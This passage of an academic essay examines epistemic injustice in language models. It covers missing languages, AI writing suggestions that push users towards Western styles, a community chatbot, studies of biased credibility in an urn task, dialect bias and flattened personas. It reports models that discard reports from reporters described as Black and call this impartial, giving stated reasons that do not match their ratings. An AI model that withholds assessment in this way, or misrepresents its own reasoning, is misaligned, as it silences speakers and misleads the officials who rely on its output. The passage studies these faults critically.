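Whole languages can be nearly absent from the data. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, scored 7,613 living languages on two scales. *Vitality* combines the number of native speakers with how well the language passes between generations. *Digitality* measures its presence in web pages, Wikipedia, language archives and collections of datasets and models. They subtract one score from the other:

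$$\text{representation} = \text{digitality} - \text{vitality}.$$

A negative result means that people use the language more offline than online. Javanese, for example, has over 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms that matter most for training. Icelandic, by contrast, has a large presence there for a language with about 320,000 speakers.

Khanna and Li put about 2,000 languages, or 27 per cent, in a group they call "Invisible Giants", with high vitality and low digitality. The exact share is doubtful, because they say they divided the languages at the median on each scale, which would leave at most half with high vitality, but their two high-vitality groups add up to 60 per cent. A language can also be above the median without having millions of speakers. The contrast between Javanese and Icelandic doesn't depend on where they divided the scales.

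These figures measure text, not what models do with it. Khanna and Li expect poor model performance to discourage people from writing in their own languages online, which would leave even less text for later models, but they have no data over time to test this. A model can also learn about a concept without much text in the language it comes from. For example, people have explained the Akan concept of *okra* in English. Even a language with plenty of text can offer little help in understanding a particular experience. Very little English text from the early 1970s, for instance, would have used the term "sexual harassment".

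### Suggestions that change what people write

A model can also affect how people express concepts they already have. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five of the writers, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, which they could accept with one key.

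Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers and measured how similar the Indian and American texts on each topic were. The average similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indian writers towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse, though both effects were small. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from:

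| Texts | Correct without suggestions | Correct with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Email only | 82.9% | 60% |

The email result is the most interesting because the writers had no reason to mention Indian food or festivals, so their style must have changed. The trained program correctly identified the writer's country for 60 per cent of the emails written with suggestions. That is barely better than always guessing "India", which would have been right 55 per cent of the time because Indians wrote 36 of the 65 emails.

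The email result rests on only 118 emails in total. The similarity test counts each pair of texts as separate evidence, although every text appears in many pairs, so the result looks more certain than it is. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that this measure of similarity responds to text length, but that is less of a problem here because the texts in all four groups were similar in length.

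A change of style need not change a concept, but some of the texts suggest that the meaning changed too. One Indian writer without suggestions described Diwali as a time when the family worships the goddess Laxmi. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned the traditional lamps but otherwise wrote mostly about family gatherings, gifts, "happiness and warmth". A reader who knew Diwali only from the second text might think it was much like Christmas. But Agarwal and colleagues chose these texts as illustrations, and different people wrote them. To measure the difference, they could have Indian readers count the religious and regional details in every text without knowing which writers had received suggestions.

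The experiment also shows that GPT-4o had learned about Indian culture. In a preliminary check, it made Western suggestions by default but switched to Indian ones when the text included an Indian context. When Indian participants wrote about public figures, its first suggestion never matched the person they eventually chose. Most could ignore it and keep typing because they already knew whom they wanted to write about, but someone looking for a word she has never heard doesn't have that knowledge to protect her.

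*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) extends this work to complete drafts. It also cites research in which people who used a language model argued more neutrally. A neutral tone may help in a request for leave but could weaken a complaint. If Wood had written that the professor would not leave her alone and a model had changed this to "uncomfortable interactions", the official might still have filed her case under personal reasons.

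### Helping someone name an experience

There is some evidence that models can help. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, first interviewed ten LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan about social media. The main problem was that useful concepts existed but were hard to find when needed, because hostile posts and the platforms' algorithms buried them. The researchers then built Queerbot, a chatbot that combines Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a searchable collection of community resources.

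Eleven people tried Queerbot in workshops. When one of them discussed an unpleasant encounter, the chatbot brought up "misogyny", a word the participant had not used. The participant said this was like being given "a topic or an issue to explore". Others preferred its longer descriptions of them to any single label, so people don't always want a single name for what they describe. Queerbot also helped participants explain a concept to others. In one exercise, it helped them write a sympathetic reply explaining asexuality to a man whose fiancée had told him she was asexual, and who had posted that he wondered whether this was just an excuse for not being attracted to him.

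This supports the hopeful hypothesis only modestly. "Misogyny" is a well-known word, and several participants already described themselves in much more specialized terms, so their position was closer to Wendy Sanford's than to Wood's. Chen and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts and had no comparison group. They also can't tell how much of the benefit came from the model rather than the community's collection, which might have helped nearly as much with an ordinary search box.

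One participant added that people who are still unsure of their identity cannot be expected to check what a chatbot tells them. Being confidently given the wrong name for their identity could leave them worse off than having no name for it.

Kay and colleagues include "generating hermeneutical resources" among their remedies for the injustices they describe. Queerbot suggests a more limited remedy, in which a community chooses the concepts and the model helps people find them.

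### Telling the failures apart

None of these studies separates the three failures. Researchers could do so by working with a community that already has a concept and is willing to share it. Where a developer has published its training data, they could search for the term. They could then run three tests:

1. Ask the model to explain the term, both in English and in the community's own language.
2. Give it members' accounts of the relevant experience with the term removed, and count how often it offers the term. Repeat this with more clues about who is speaking.
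3. Ask it to apply the term to new cases, and have members judge the answers without knowing which came from the model and which from other members.

For someone who describes an experience, the chance of getting a usable concept is roughly

$$P(\text{known}) \times P(\text{produced}\mid\text{known}) \times P(\text{meaning kept}\mid\text{produced}).$$

Suppose the results were 0.95, 0.04 and 0.5. Their product is 0.019, or about one person in fifty. Adding enough training text to raise the first figure to 1 would increase the product only to 0.02. If a collection like Queerbot's raised the second figure to 0.6, the product would be 0.285, but half the people who received the term would still get it with the wrong meaning.

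The researchers should also give the same accounts to the people someone would otherwise ask, such as doctors or council officials. A model that offers the right concept to only one person in fifty would still improve on officials who never offer it.

The second test matters most for computed reflection. The travelling woman can tell a chatbot that it has misunderstood her and explain in more detail. If the council instead asks a machine what the residents would conclude after a year's thought, she may never get to describe her life to it. The answer would then omit any concept that the model produces only when someone like her prompts it, even though the model could have defined that concept correctly.

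## Whether hiding or ignoring identity restores a speaker's credibility

Even if a model interpreted the travelling woman's letter correctly, there would still be the question of how much weight to give it. Suppose the council uses a model to estimate from three thousand comments how often the shelter turns people away. Some of the writers mention that they are black, foreign or homeless, and the council doesn't want this to count against them. It could hide these details by deleting them before the model processes the comments, or leave them in and instruct the model to ignore them. Both approaches seem to follow Fricker's rule that credibility should match the evidence, since a writer's race is not evidence of what happened at the shelter.

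Recent experiments give reasons for caution about both ignoring and hiding a speaker's identity. A model that ignores the identity sometimes also ignores the speaker's report, and deleting an identity label leaves other clues to who is speaking.

### What a report is worth

Researchers can measure how much credibility a speaker loses only if they know how reliable the speaker is. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task in which the speaker's reliability is known. The task has two urns of coloured chips, one mostly red and the other mostly blue in the same proportion. The model sees one chip drawn from an urn and has to judge which urn it came from. Another participant sees a second chip and reports its colour, truthfully 80 per cent of the time. The model is not told this figure and has to rate the participant's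 reliability on a scale where 1 means always right and 0.5 means no better than a coin toss.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the chips in the red urn are red, that 70 per cent of those in the blue urn are blue, and that each urn is equally likely. To keep the sum short, leave out the model's own chip. If the red urn is in use, the participant reports red when she draws red and tells the truth, or draws blue and misreports it. The chance of a red report is

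$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

If the blue urn is in use, the chance of a red report is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the red urn. A red report should therefore move the model's belief in the red urn from 0.50 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.38) = 0.62. If the model rates the participant's accuracy at 0.5, a red report is equally likely from either urn, so the report leaves its belief at 0.50.

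Arnold and colleagues kept the evidence the same and changed only the description of the participant. There were 22 descriptions, including "another participant", someone left-handed, "a Black participant" and "a white elementary school girl". They ran each one 30 times on ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes 6,600 sessions in English. (A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as low or high reasoning effort.)

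### Reports that count for nothing

Models often gave a reliability of exactly 0.5, which Arnold and colleagues call declining to assess the reporter. This differs from strong distrust. At most 1.4 per cent of answers in any configuration were above 0.5 but no higher than 0.6, so the models either trusted the reporter a good deal or gave the report no weight, rather than moving gradually from trust into doubt.

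The widest racial gap appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, at high reasoning effort. It declined to assess Black-described reporters 46 per cent of the time and white-described reporters 9 per cent of the time. When it did assess reporters, it trusted the Black-described ones slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81.

Models tended to justify a decline as impartial, with statements such as "the participant's race and age are not used in the assessment". But a rating of 0.5 is a strong claim, because it implies that someone looking at a chip is no more likely to name its colour correctly than someone guessing. Luna usually gave reporters described as white about 0.8, although it had no more evidence that they were honest.

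Each decline costs the reporter the difference between the trust they would otherwise have received and one half. Arnold and colleagues therefore define the deficit as

$$\text{deficit} = \text{decline rate} \times \left(\text{trust when assessed} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This deficit is 0.46 × 0.35, or about 0.16, for Luna's Black-described reporters and 0.09 × 0.31, or about 0.03, for the white-described ones. Subtracting it from each group's trust when assessed gives averages over all sessions of 0.69 and 0.78, respectively. An auditor who looked only at the assessed reports would find a small advantage for Black-described reporters. An auditor who compared the overall averages would find a disadvantage of 0.09, but would miss that the declines alone lowered the average for Black-described reporters by 0.13 more than for white-described ones.

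The average can also hide the problem completely. Luna declined to assess a Black male professor 27 per cent of the time and a white male professor 10 per cent, yet both averaged 0.77. Those figures imply that Luna's trust was about 0.87 and 0.80 when it did assess them, and that the declines lowered the averages by about 0.10 and 0.03. Each professor had only 30 sessions, so the difference of eight declines against three could easily be chance. The main gap, 69 declines in 150 sessions against 13 in 150, is much less likely to be. Still, the example shows why equal averages don't mean equal treatment, since a man who speaks once at a public meeting gains nothing from the extra trust that someone else of his race receives at the next one.

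The other configurations behaved very differently:

| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black-described | Declined, white-described | Trust when assessed, Black-described | Trust when assessed, white-described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
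| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Terra discarded more reports from participants described as white, Haiku discarded most reports from anyone with a description, and Opus never discarded any. In 66 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1 sessions with a reporter described as Black, and 41 per cent of those with a reporter described as white, a safety filter blocked the whole request before the model could answer.

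Arnold and colleagues blame alignment, the later training meant to make a model follow rules such as not judging people by race. A model can obey that rule by disregarding the person's race while still considering their report, or by disregarding both. Disregarding both is less likely to count against the model, because it can't misjudge a report it doesn't consider.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it didn't compare models before and after alignment. Some of the results also fit it badly. Harmless details such as being tall or left-handed also made declines more common. Luna discarded 67 per cent of reports from an "Indigenous" participant but cited identity in only 3 per cent of its explanations, compared with 65 per cent for "Black". When Arnold and colleagues repeated the test in Spanish on the OpenAI models, no explanation mentioned *negro*,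 but 70 per cent of those for declining an *afrodescendiente* participant mentioned *afrodescendiente*. So the stated reasons depend more on the word used than on the group it names. They also don't reliably match the numbers given with them. One model wrote that it had no independent information about a reporter's honesty and gave 0.5, while another wrote that it had no track record for a reporter and gave 0.9.

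### Warnings, instructions and scores

Luna's racial gap grew from 21 percentage points at low reasoning effort to 37 at high effort, so reasoning for longer did not lead it to disregard the irrelevant description. This is only one model, but the result is some evidence against the expectation that more reasoning removes a model's biases.

Arnold and colleagues then tried two instructions that a worried official might write. The first warned Luna, at low effort, that the reports were not always accurate. Luna's trust in the reporters it assessed fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77, but the share of Black-described reporters it declined rose from 34 to 72 per cent, and the share of white-described reporters rose from 13 to 37 per cent. The gap widened from 21 to 35 percentage points. The second instruction told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter like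 any other participant. The model then declined between 63 and 93 per cent of every group, including reporters with no description, which may be more equal, but only because it turned away most reporters in every group.

Scoring the model's trust against what turned out to be true worked better. Each session now lasted twelve rounds with the same reporter, and in each round the model earned

$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{stated reliability} - \text{outcome})^2,$$

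where the outcome is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. A model that always states 0.5 earns 0.75 every round. With a reporter who is right 80 per cent of the time, a model that states 0.8 earns 0.96 for each true report and 0.36 for each false one, an average of 0.84. Discarding the reports is safe but costs points.

The scoring helped reliably only when the model was shown whether each report had been true. When Luna was given scores but not the truth, it declined in nearly every first round and stayed at 0.5 throughout. When it was shown the reporter's chip after each round, its trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76, equally for reporters described as Black and those described as white. It followed a simple rule that estimates reliability as (true reports + 1) / (total reports + 2), which gives 0.5 with no record and 10/13, or 0.77, after nine true reports out of eleven. In four of the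 five configurations that Arnold and colleagues tested this way, the racial gap was below 0.02 by the last rounds.

This supports Anderson's view that changing an institution can do more than urging hearers to be fair. But most of the models reached equality by distrusting reporters in general at the start. Both OpenAI models and Sonnet declined 80 to 100 per cent of reporters in the first round, before there was any record. A person who writes to the council only once never gets past that round. Scoring also requires someone to find out what was true. The council could check the shelter's log to see whether it was full on a certain night, but it couldn't use a log to establish whether the staff make people feel unwelcome.

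### A smaller effect from one training recipe

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) made the comparison that the urn experiment lacks, by testing models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To study the effect of social class, they had each model judge whether a social-media post was true, using claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated. They gave the same invented poster different jobs, such as line cook and accountant, and measured how much the job changed the probability of the answer "False".

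Of the six model families tested, only two showed a reliable increase in doubt of lower-status posters. Developers had trained both with versions of Tülu 3, an openly published recipe. Meta's own training of the same original Llama model didn't produce the effect, so the recipe matters more than the model it starts from. The increase was under one percentage point in each case.

In one of the two models, OLMo-2 32B, AlDahoul and Zaki also looked at how the change came about. They could read the poster's job from the model's internal activity almost perfectly at every stage of training, so training hadn't made the model better at detecting it. But a lower-status job nudged the original model towards "True" and the trained one towards "False". The verdicts differed with the poster's job in only about 2 per cent of pairs at any stage. These differences slightly favoured lower-status posters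 in the original model and were about even in the trained one, so by this measure training mostly removed a leniency towards lower-status posters.

None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested doubted lower-status posters more. This null result is stronger evidence than most because all seven models did react when the profile recorded two earlier false posts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly lenient towards lower-status posters, yet it discarded about three-quarters of the described reporters' reports in the urn experiment, so how a model treats speakers in one task is a poor guide to how it will treat them in another.

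It is also easy to see such small effects where none exist. Training changed some models' reactions to a poster's favourite colour by as much as it changed their reactions to the poster's job. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore counted a job effect only if it exceeded the usual change for irrelevant details. Several of their earlier findings failed further checks.

### Opinions that fit the speaker

Nationality can have much larger effects, at least when a model rates opinions instead of factual reports. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model rated each statement ten times, with no source or with a source such as "a person" or "a person from China", for a total of 192,000 ratings.

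All four models gave statements lower agreement ratings when the stated source was a Chinese person. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about 6 points out of 100 compared with no source. On international politics its drop was 24 points, compared with 14 for Grok 2 and under 5 for the models from OpenAI and Mistral. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 when it came from "a person" and at 0 when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

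The effect could also reverse. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with Chinese sources and slightly less with American ones. Grok 2 rated a defence of universal public health care at 95 when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale conclude that the models take a shortcut, judging a statement against the views expected of someone of that nationality, rather than expressing xenophobia.

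If so, the shortcut is worst for dissenters. A Chinese supporter of Taiwan's independence loses credibility because most people would not expect the view from her. Emmalon Davis objected to audiences that treat one speaker as the spokesperson for a whole group, and here a model gives the speaker a lower rating for departing from the view expected of her group. However, agreement isn't quite the same as credibility, and a low rating may reflect disagreement with the opinion or only an unusual pairing of speaker and opinion. The four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

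The fit between speaker and message also mattered in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which used models to repeat an experiment where people rated the same meaningless, profound-sounding statements from a scientist or a spiritual guru. People had given the scientist more credibility, but the models favoured the guru unless he used the vocabulary of physics.

A speaker's institution can matter more than the speaker's identity. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models conflicting claims about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. Eleven of the models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. Gender, age and academic titles had only weak effects, and most of the models slightly favoured women and older people. Such a model could side with the council's report against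 the man who sleeps at the shelter without any prejudice about his identity. Trusting an official source is often sensible, but it still disadvantages the man if the council has never asked anyone who sleeps there. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference. Campaigners could exploit this by sending the same comment many times.

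### Hiding who is speaking

Deleting a description seems to work better than telling a model to ignore it. In one comparison, Arnold and colleagues found that a model discarded 13 per cent of reports from an undescribed participant, 17 per cent from a white elementary-school boy and 77 per cent from a Black elementary-school boy. If nobody had mentioned the Black boy's race and age, the model would presumably have treated his reports like the undescribed participant's.

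Identity is harder to remove from a comment about a shelter, because who the writer is often explains how he knows. If the man writes that he has slept there every night since March, the council could hide his homelessness by deleting that sentence, but it would also delete the best reason to believe what he says about nights at the shelter.

His way of writing may identify him anyway. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave texts in African American English and standard American English to 12 models, the latest of them GPT-4, without mentioning race. The models associated the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and on average these associations were more negative than any researchers had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs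 and chose the death penalty for them more often in a hypothetical murder trial. When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name, the associations were much more positive. Training on human feedback had widened this difference by improving what the models produced about the named group while leaving their response to the dialect unchanged.

Those models are now old, and later tests have had more mixed results. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten openly available models on adjectives for tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both attracted more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English attracted fewer, so sounding Nigerian did not by itself lead to more negative descriptions. But the effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial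 differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. For pidgin speakers, the models also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. A language model generated the two Nigerian versions, though native speakers checked them.

The result also depends on how researchers present the dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more bias when a model compared two speakers directly than when it judged each alone, and more still when the researchers labelled the dialects. Retraining reduced the bias for some traits, but the gains didn't hold consistently in direct comparisons. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, studied requests to two models rather than testimony. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. Refusals almost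 disappeared when the request itself was in a few words of dialect, though the answers were less cautious on sensitive subjects.

The council could hide dialect by having a model rewrite every comment in standard English, but this would change the testimony to protect the speaker. The travelling woman's own word for being moved on would be among the first the model replaced.

The council also cannot correct for all this with a fixed adjustment. Even Fricker's virtuous hearer has to know which way her judgement is off before she can compensate. Raising the trust given to reporters described as Black would bring Luna's average closer to what their reports warranted, but would move Opus's further away because it was already too high. Any correction has to start from a test of the particular model on the task it will do, with the cues that real comments contain.

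### Whether the wrong needs a prejudiced hearer

AlDahoul and Zaki call it a form of testimonial injustice when a system doubts a claim because of who makes it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) notes that Fricker's central case also requires identity prejudice to cause the loss of credibility. Arnold and colleagues connect Luna's declines with Fricker's concept, but say that these arise "from the correction for prejudice rather than from prejudice itself". If they are right, the declines fall outside Fricker's central case.

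The dialect results come closer to it. Fricker doesn't require prejudice to be a belief, so a model might be prejudiced even if it believes nothing. But she does require something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement. A model that links a dialect with laziness has picked up the association from prejudiced writers, and the association affects its output as a prejudice affects a juror's judgement. But we can criticize the juror for listening badly, even if his upbringing excuses him, because we can ask him to listen well. We probably can't ask this of a model, as opposed to the people who train and use it.

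One response is to measure the loss of credibility and set aside the question of prejudice. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, represent testimonial injustice as the absolute difference between a speaker's reliability and the credibility they receive. The reporters in the urn experiment were right 80 per cent of the time. Luna gave reporters described as Black an average credibility of 0.69, a deficit of 0.11, while Opus gave them 0.91, an excess of 0.11. The formula therefore gives the same figure for too little trust and too much, although Fricker regards only the first as the central wrong. Quaresmini and colleagues intend it for deficits and leave excess credibility to later work. They also accept that such a measure doesn't capture everything that makes the treatment wrongful.

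Luna's declines fit better with the structural form of testimonial injustice that Fricker accepted from Anderson. An official who reads the model's estimate of how often the shelter turns people away is in much the same position as the courts in Anderson's example, which use an out-of-date list of experts. He may be fair to everyone he hears from and not know that the estimate gives no weight to some of the comments. Unlike the experts missing from the list, the people who wrote those comments did speak, so their treatment also resembles what Dotson calls testimonial quieting.

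On this account, the people who choose and rely on the model are responsible. The council could plead bad luck the first time it used such a model, like Fricker's ethicist with the misleading directory. It would lose that excuse once somebody had submitted the same comment under several descriptions of the speaker and found that the model gave it no weight under some of them.

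## Whether simulated speakers and machine summaries preserve minority views

Even if a model gives every comment the weight it deserves, the council could still miss some residents' views. Councillors won't read three thousand comments about the shelter, so they will see only what the model writes, which might be a short summary or a discussion among personas that stand in for the residents. The travelling woman's view reaches them only if the model includes it and states it accurately.

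### A group's own speech and outsiders' imitations

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether personas resemble the people they stand for. The study, conducted in the summer of 2023, recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as members of their own group, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, as when a White person wrote as a Black person. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small openly available models then answered the same questions as members of each group. Each source supplied 100 answers per group and question.

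The researchers compared the answers by how close they were in meaning. For each model answer, they found the nearest answer by a real member of the group and the nearest imitation by an outsider. If the imitations were nearer on average, by more than chance would explain, the persona sounded more like an outsider's idea of the group than like the group. The result could depend on the measure of nearness, so they used six, which makes 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

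On a question about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today, the White persona was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, the persona with impaired vision in 18, and the non-binary persona in 16. Across 48 comparisons on two political questions, the non-binary persona was closer to the imitations most often, in 32, followed by the personas with impaired vision and from Generation Z in 27 each, the female persona in 26, and the White persona in only 15. The effect disappeared in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to the answers.

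When asked about immigration and told to write as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 gave an answer that included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imitating a blind one might write this after assuming that blindness must be relevant to the answer.

Wang and colleagues blame the training text. Web pages seldom record their authors' identities, so a phrase like "a blind person" comes mostly from writing *about* blind people, much of it by sighted people. The result for White people fits this explanation, since they rarely mention their own race but others do. The fault therefore isn't limited to marginalized groups. They may still be the only ones harmed, because a council that reads a poor imitation of a White homeowner will soon meet real ones but may never meet another traveller.

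These counts show how often differences were significant, not how large they were. The six measures all use the same answers, so they are not independent tests, but they agree well enough that a quirk of one measure is unlikely to explain the differences. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought Black personas closer to what Black participants had written. Names can't help much with blind or non-binary personas, because a name doesn't usually reveal either identity.

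The same experiment measured *flattening*, a loss of variety within a group. The researchers counted unusual words and phrases, measured how far apart the answers were and how widely they spread, and counted how many points on a five-point scale they covered. On nearly every measure, for nearly every group, the models' answers varied less than people's. A hundred answers from either GPT model usually covered only three of the five points. Non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while one real participant said that "he" and "they" were equally fine. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. By the time GPT-4's vocabulary was as varied as people's, it was writing nonsense, and the meanings of its answers still varied less.

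### Personas in newer models

Those four models are now old, but several tests of newer ones have found similar faults. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared five models and again found that the self-descriptions of non-binary personas varied the least and used the most words that mark out a group, while those of male personas were among the most varied. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that answers from personas of Bangladeshis, defined by religion, gender or political party, were much worse than human answers.

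Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, looked at whole populations of personas. They invented 1,144 people, each with 26 attributes such as country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models play them. (None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.) The personas answered a personality questionnaire of 44 questions, and Xiao and colleagues compared the results with those of 2,058 real people. One of their measures is the number of answer options that a population effectively uses:

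$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2},$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of people who choose option *c*. If everyone gives the same answer, *E* is 1, and if they divide equally among five options, it is 5. Real people averaged 3.69. Seven of the eight models fell below that, and in the lowest, at 1.36, 84 per cent of all answers were the neutral one in the middle. Creating more personas hardly helped, because the new ones mostly resembled those already there.

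Models that followed their instructions closely had the opposite fault of exaggerating the differences between personas. When Xiao and colleagues told some personas to be high in a trait and others low, the models that followed instructions most closely put the two groups roughly 8 to 14 standard deviations apart. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between human groups, which seldom exceed 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, since they had asked for high and low personas. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people differ by about 4 standard deviations, so the models exaggerated the difference by a factor of about two or three.

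On moral questions, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in its answers. A persona can therefore be a caricature in one task and have almost no effect in another, and a council would not know which to expect.

Newer models do better at predicting how groups differ on average. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a purpose-built system and two recent Claude models correctly predicted the direction of group differences 81 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model using demographic facts. A council could learn from such a system that tenants are more likely than homeowners to want the shelter open, but not why some tenants want it closed.

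### Agents built from long interviews

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from giving models much more information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5. An automated interviewer asked each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on social issues for about two hours, and the participants also answered surveys. A model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, as it predicted each person would, without seeing that person's answers to those questions.

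| What the model knew about the person | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person had written about themselves | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, so the demographic personas provided almost no information about individuals. Two weeks later, participants repeated their own answers only 79.5 per cent of the time. Interviews and surveys together therefore closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the demographic personas' accuracy and that rate.

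They also reduced flattening. Demographic personas varied less than the real participants, and the richer information closed 57 per cent of that gap. It made simulated attitudes depend less on ideology but did not help predict how people played games for real money. Much of the flattening in other experiments seems to come from giving the model too little information. Given a description such as "a retired bus driver who once slept rough", the model has to fill in most of the person, and it does so with typical details.

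However, the remedy removes much of what made personas attractive, because somebody has to find the man from the shelter and persuade him to talk for two hours. By then the council has his testimony and needs the agent only for questions nobody asked him. Accuracy could also be much lower for a small group than the 73 per cent average. And because the agents chose from fixed answers, an agent for the travelling woman could pick the right box on a form she would have refused to fill in.

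### An index of shared reasoning

A discussion needs participants who are accurate and who respond to one another. The *Deliberative Reason Index* measures one result of people responding to one another, and it rose in most of the 19 human forums that Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues examined. Participants rate a set of statements about the issue, called *considerations*, and rank some policies. The index measures how closely agreement between participants on the considerations matches their agreement on the policies.

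Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \big|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\big|.$$

*C* is a person's ratings of the considerations, *P* is their ranking of the policies, and *n*<sub>p</sub> is the number of pairs of people. The correlation ρ is 1 when two people rank the items in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

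Suppose the town is choosing between keeping the shelter, replacing it with permanent rooms, and closing it. The man who sleeps there ranks the options in that order, and the landlord ranks them in reverse. They also disagree about every consideration. A tenant agrees with the man about every consideration, but she ranks the rooms first, closure second and the shelter last. After a discussion, she moves the shelter to second, and nobody else changes anything.

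| Pair | Considerations | Policies before | Difference before | Policies after | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man and tenant | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man and landlord | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Tenant and landlord | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With three pairs, the index rises from 1 − (2/3) × 3 = −1 to 1 − (2/3) × 1 = 0.33. The man and the landlord disagree as much as ever, but this doesn't lower the score, because their disagreement about the shelter matches their disagreement about homelessness. The index therefore doesn't reward a group simply for reaching a consensus. (Flechtner says that it runs from −1 to 1. By this formula it can fall to −3, when two people agree on every consideration and rank the policies in opposite orders.)

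The index has two weaknesses that matter for machines. Three people with identical answers would score a perfect 1 even if they had never had anything to reconcile. The index would also have risen if the tenant had kept her ranking and changed her opinions about homelessness to suit it, which most people would call rationalization.

### Simulated citizens' assemblies

Flechtner used the index to study groups of five language-model agents. He tested 11 configurations of models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In two of the three conditions, the agents filled in the survey, discussed the topic for two rounds, and filled in the survey again. Some of these groups were told only to deliberate, while others were also told to give reasons, consider one another's perspectives and avoid premature consensus. In the third condition, the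 agents took the survey twice with no discussion. Flechtner ran each combination of topic, configuration and condition five times, for a total of 1,980 runs.

An automated tool rated the discussions for qualities such as respect and justification. Flechtner also measured *diversity*, the average distance between two participants' complete sets of answers. The model figures below for the index and diversity come from the groups with detailed instructions.

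| | Groups of models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
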